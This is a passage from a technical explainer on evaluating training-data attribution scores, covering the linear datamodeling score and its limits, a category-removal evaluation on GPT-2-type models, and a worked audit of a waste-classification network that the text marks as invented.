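| BERT, QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 19,000 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 3,600 |

An LDS of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 with one run per subset would be close to the best possible result. Vary and colleagues correct for the noise between runs by training at least two models per subset, estimating the noise from the difference between them, and subtracting it from the variance. With two runs per subset, they could reproduce the usual five-run LDS with a half to a fifth of the retrainings. They also correct a bias from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

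The scored models and the retrained models should have different seeds, and the result needs an error bar. *Better Hessians Matter* computes one by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the average for many random resamples of the data. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) says this much retraining takes a prohibitive amount of compute for tuning. But the same retrained models can be used to test every damping value and parameter subset, so more retraining is needed only if the training setup changes.

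### What LDS can't say about one example

An LDS can be high even if an important score is badly wrong. Suppose one of 50,000 examples has an effect 20 times the typical size. That example accounts for only 0.8% of the variance between subsets, so giving its score the wrong sign would lower a perfect LDS to about 0.98. But a single score that is far too large can halve a perfect LDS, because every subset with that example then ranks above every subset without it.

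Redundant examples can also make leave-one-out effects and LDS disagree. Suppose two training images are identical and the model needs at least one of them to classify a test image correctly. Removing only one leaves the other, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. Across random halves of the data, however, each image helps on average, so a method that gives both a positive score does better on LDS.

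LDS can also be low because the effects of removing different training data aren't additive. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a model that predicted the results of training on different subsets with a rank correlation of 0.738. When the same model was reduced to one score per group of training data, its LDS was 0.386. The amount of data removed also matters. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more data, so influence scores could fail to predict the effect of removing half the data and still be accurate for small removals.

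For a list of influential examples, a better test is to remove the top 20 together and retrain. If each has an effect of 0.001 and the effects add up, the total is 0.02, and the test needs two runs per arm instead of 800. Removing 20 random examples provides a control. The test can confirm that the list as a whole matters, but some of the 20 examples may still have no effect.

### A controlled evaluation on language models

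The evaluation that Sindlinger and colleagues published in November 2026 removes a whole category of data instead of random subsets. It has three steps:

1. Find all the training sentences with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself") or two entities that together express a fact.
2. Train one GPT-2-type model with these sentences and one without them. Keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong.
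3. Compute influence scores for the full model and check whether the highest-scoring training sentences have the property.

For the grammatical properties, each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the ranking used the difference in a training sentence's influence on the two. The second step worked well for most of these properties. In the largest model, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, from 86% to 54% (guessing gives 50%). It worked less well for facts, where accuracy fell by less than four percentage points.

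With the best influence method, the share of the top ten sentences that had the property was up to 86% for sentences like "there are few cars", up to 51% for "anymore" and similar words, and 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, it was at most 35%. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and gradient similarity, which doesn't use curvature, was generally the weakest.

This evaluation tests whether a category of data is responsible for a behaviour and whether the scores identify that category, which leave-one-out retraining does not test. It can find an effect even if thousands of similar sentences make each one redundant. It is also practical for language models trained from scratch, where measuring the effect of removing single examples would be infeasible.

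The share of sentences with the property doesn't measure the size or sign of any one example's effect. The scores couldn't predict the size anyway, because Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same length. A share of 30% doesn't mean that the other 70% are errors, since a sentence without the property can also influence the model. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". A high share doesn't prove that the influence estimates are accurate either, because an ordinary keyword search found reflexive pronouns with 100% precision without using the model. Each setting also used only one random seed.

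### An invented audit

This example and its numbers are invented. A recycling company trained a network on 40,000 photographs to classify waste as one of six materials, but the network keeps classifying one kind of glass bottle as plastic. The company wants to use last-layer scores to choose photographs for relabelling. It also suspects that one supplier's photograph, A, caused the error on a particular test image, and it is considering withholding the supplier's payment.

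The engineers first compare last-layer and full-model scores for 20 misclassified bottles, using the same damping for both. For five of the bottles, they score the whole training set.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Median ratio of last-layer to full-model score | 0.35 (middle half: 0.1 to 0.9) |
| Same sign, all pairs | 68% |
| Same sign, 100 largest full-model scores | 94% |
| Rank correlation | 0.58 |
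| Full-model top 50 that are also in the last-layer top 50 | 31 |
| Full-model top 50 that are in the last-layer top 500 | 46 |

The ratio varies too much for rescaling to work, and the last-layer ranking isn't good enough to use directly. But the last-layer top 500 contains nearly all the photographs that are most influential in the full model. The engineers therefore decide to use last-layer scores only to pick those 500, and to rescore them with the full model.

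The next test compares the full-model scores with the PBRF for 40 photographs. The correlation is 0.97, and the slope is close to 1 except for two photographs with a leverage of about 0.4, which are then corrected. Further training with and without each photograph gives a correlation of 0.81. The solver works, and the scores describe the existing model fairly well.

The engineers consider retraining from scratch and train ten models on all the data to measure the noise. The loss on the test image has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. According to the full-model score, removing photograph A would lower the loss by 0.0008. Measuring this effect would take $8\times0.02^2/0.0008^2=5{,}000$ runs with photograph A and another 5,000 without it. At 15 minutes per run, that would take 2,500 hours, so the engineers decide against retraining from scratch.

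Instead, they remove the 50 most harmful photographs on the rescored shortlist for this image. The scores predict that this will lower the loss by a total of 0.03. Across ten retrained models, the loss falls by an average of 0.026, with a standard error of 0.009. Removing 50 random photographs lowers it by 0.002, well within the noise. They also train two models on each of 60 random halves of the data. After correcting for noise, the LDS is 0.45 for the full-model scores and 0.31 for the last-layer scores.

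The company uses the shortlist for relabelling, and a person checks each label before anyone changes or deletes it. The company doesn't claim that photograph A caused the error, because no test has measured the effect of removing it alone. Since the dispute is about the supplier, the engineers retrain ten models without any of the supplier's 2,000 photographs. The loss on the test image falls by 0.004, with a standard error of 0.009. This result doesn't rule out a small effect, but it isn't grounds for withholding payment, so the company pays the supplier.
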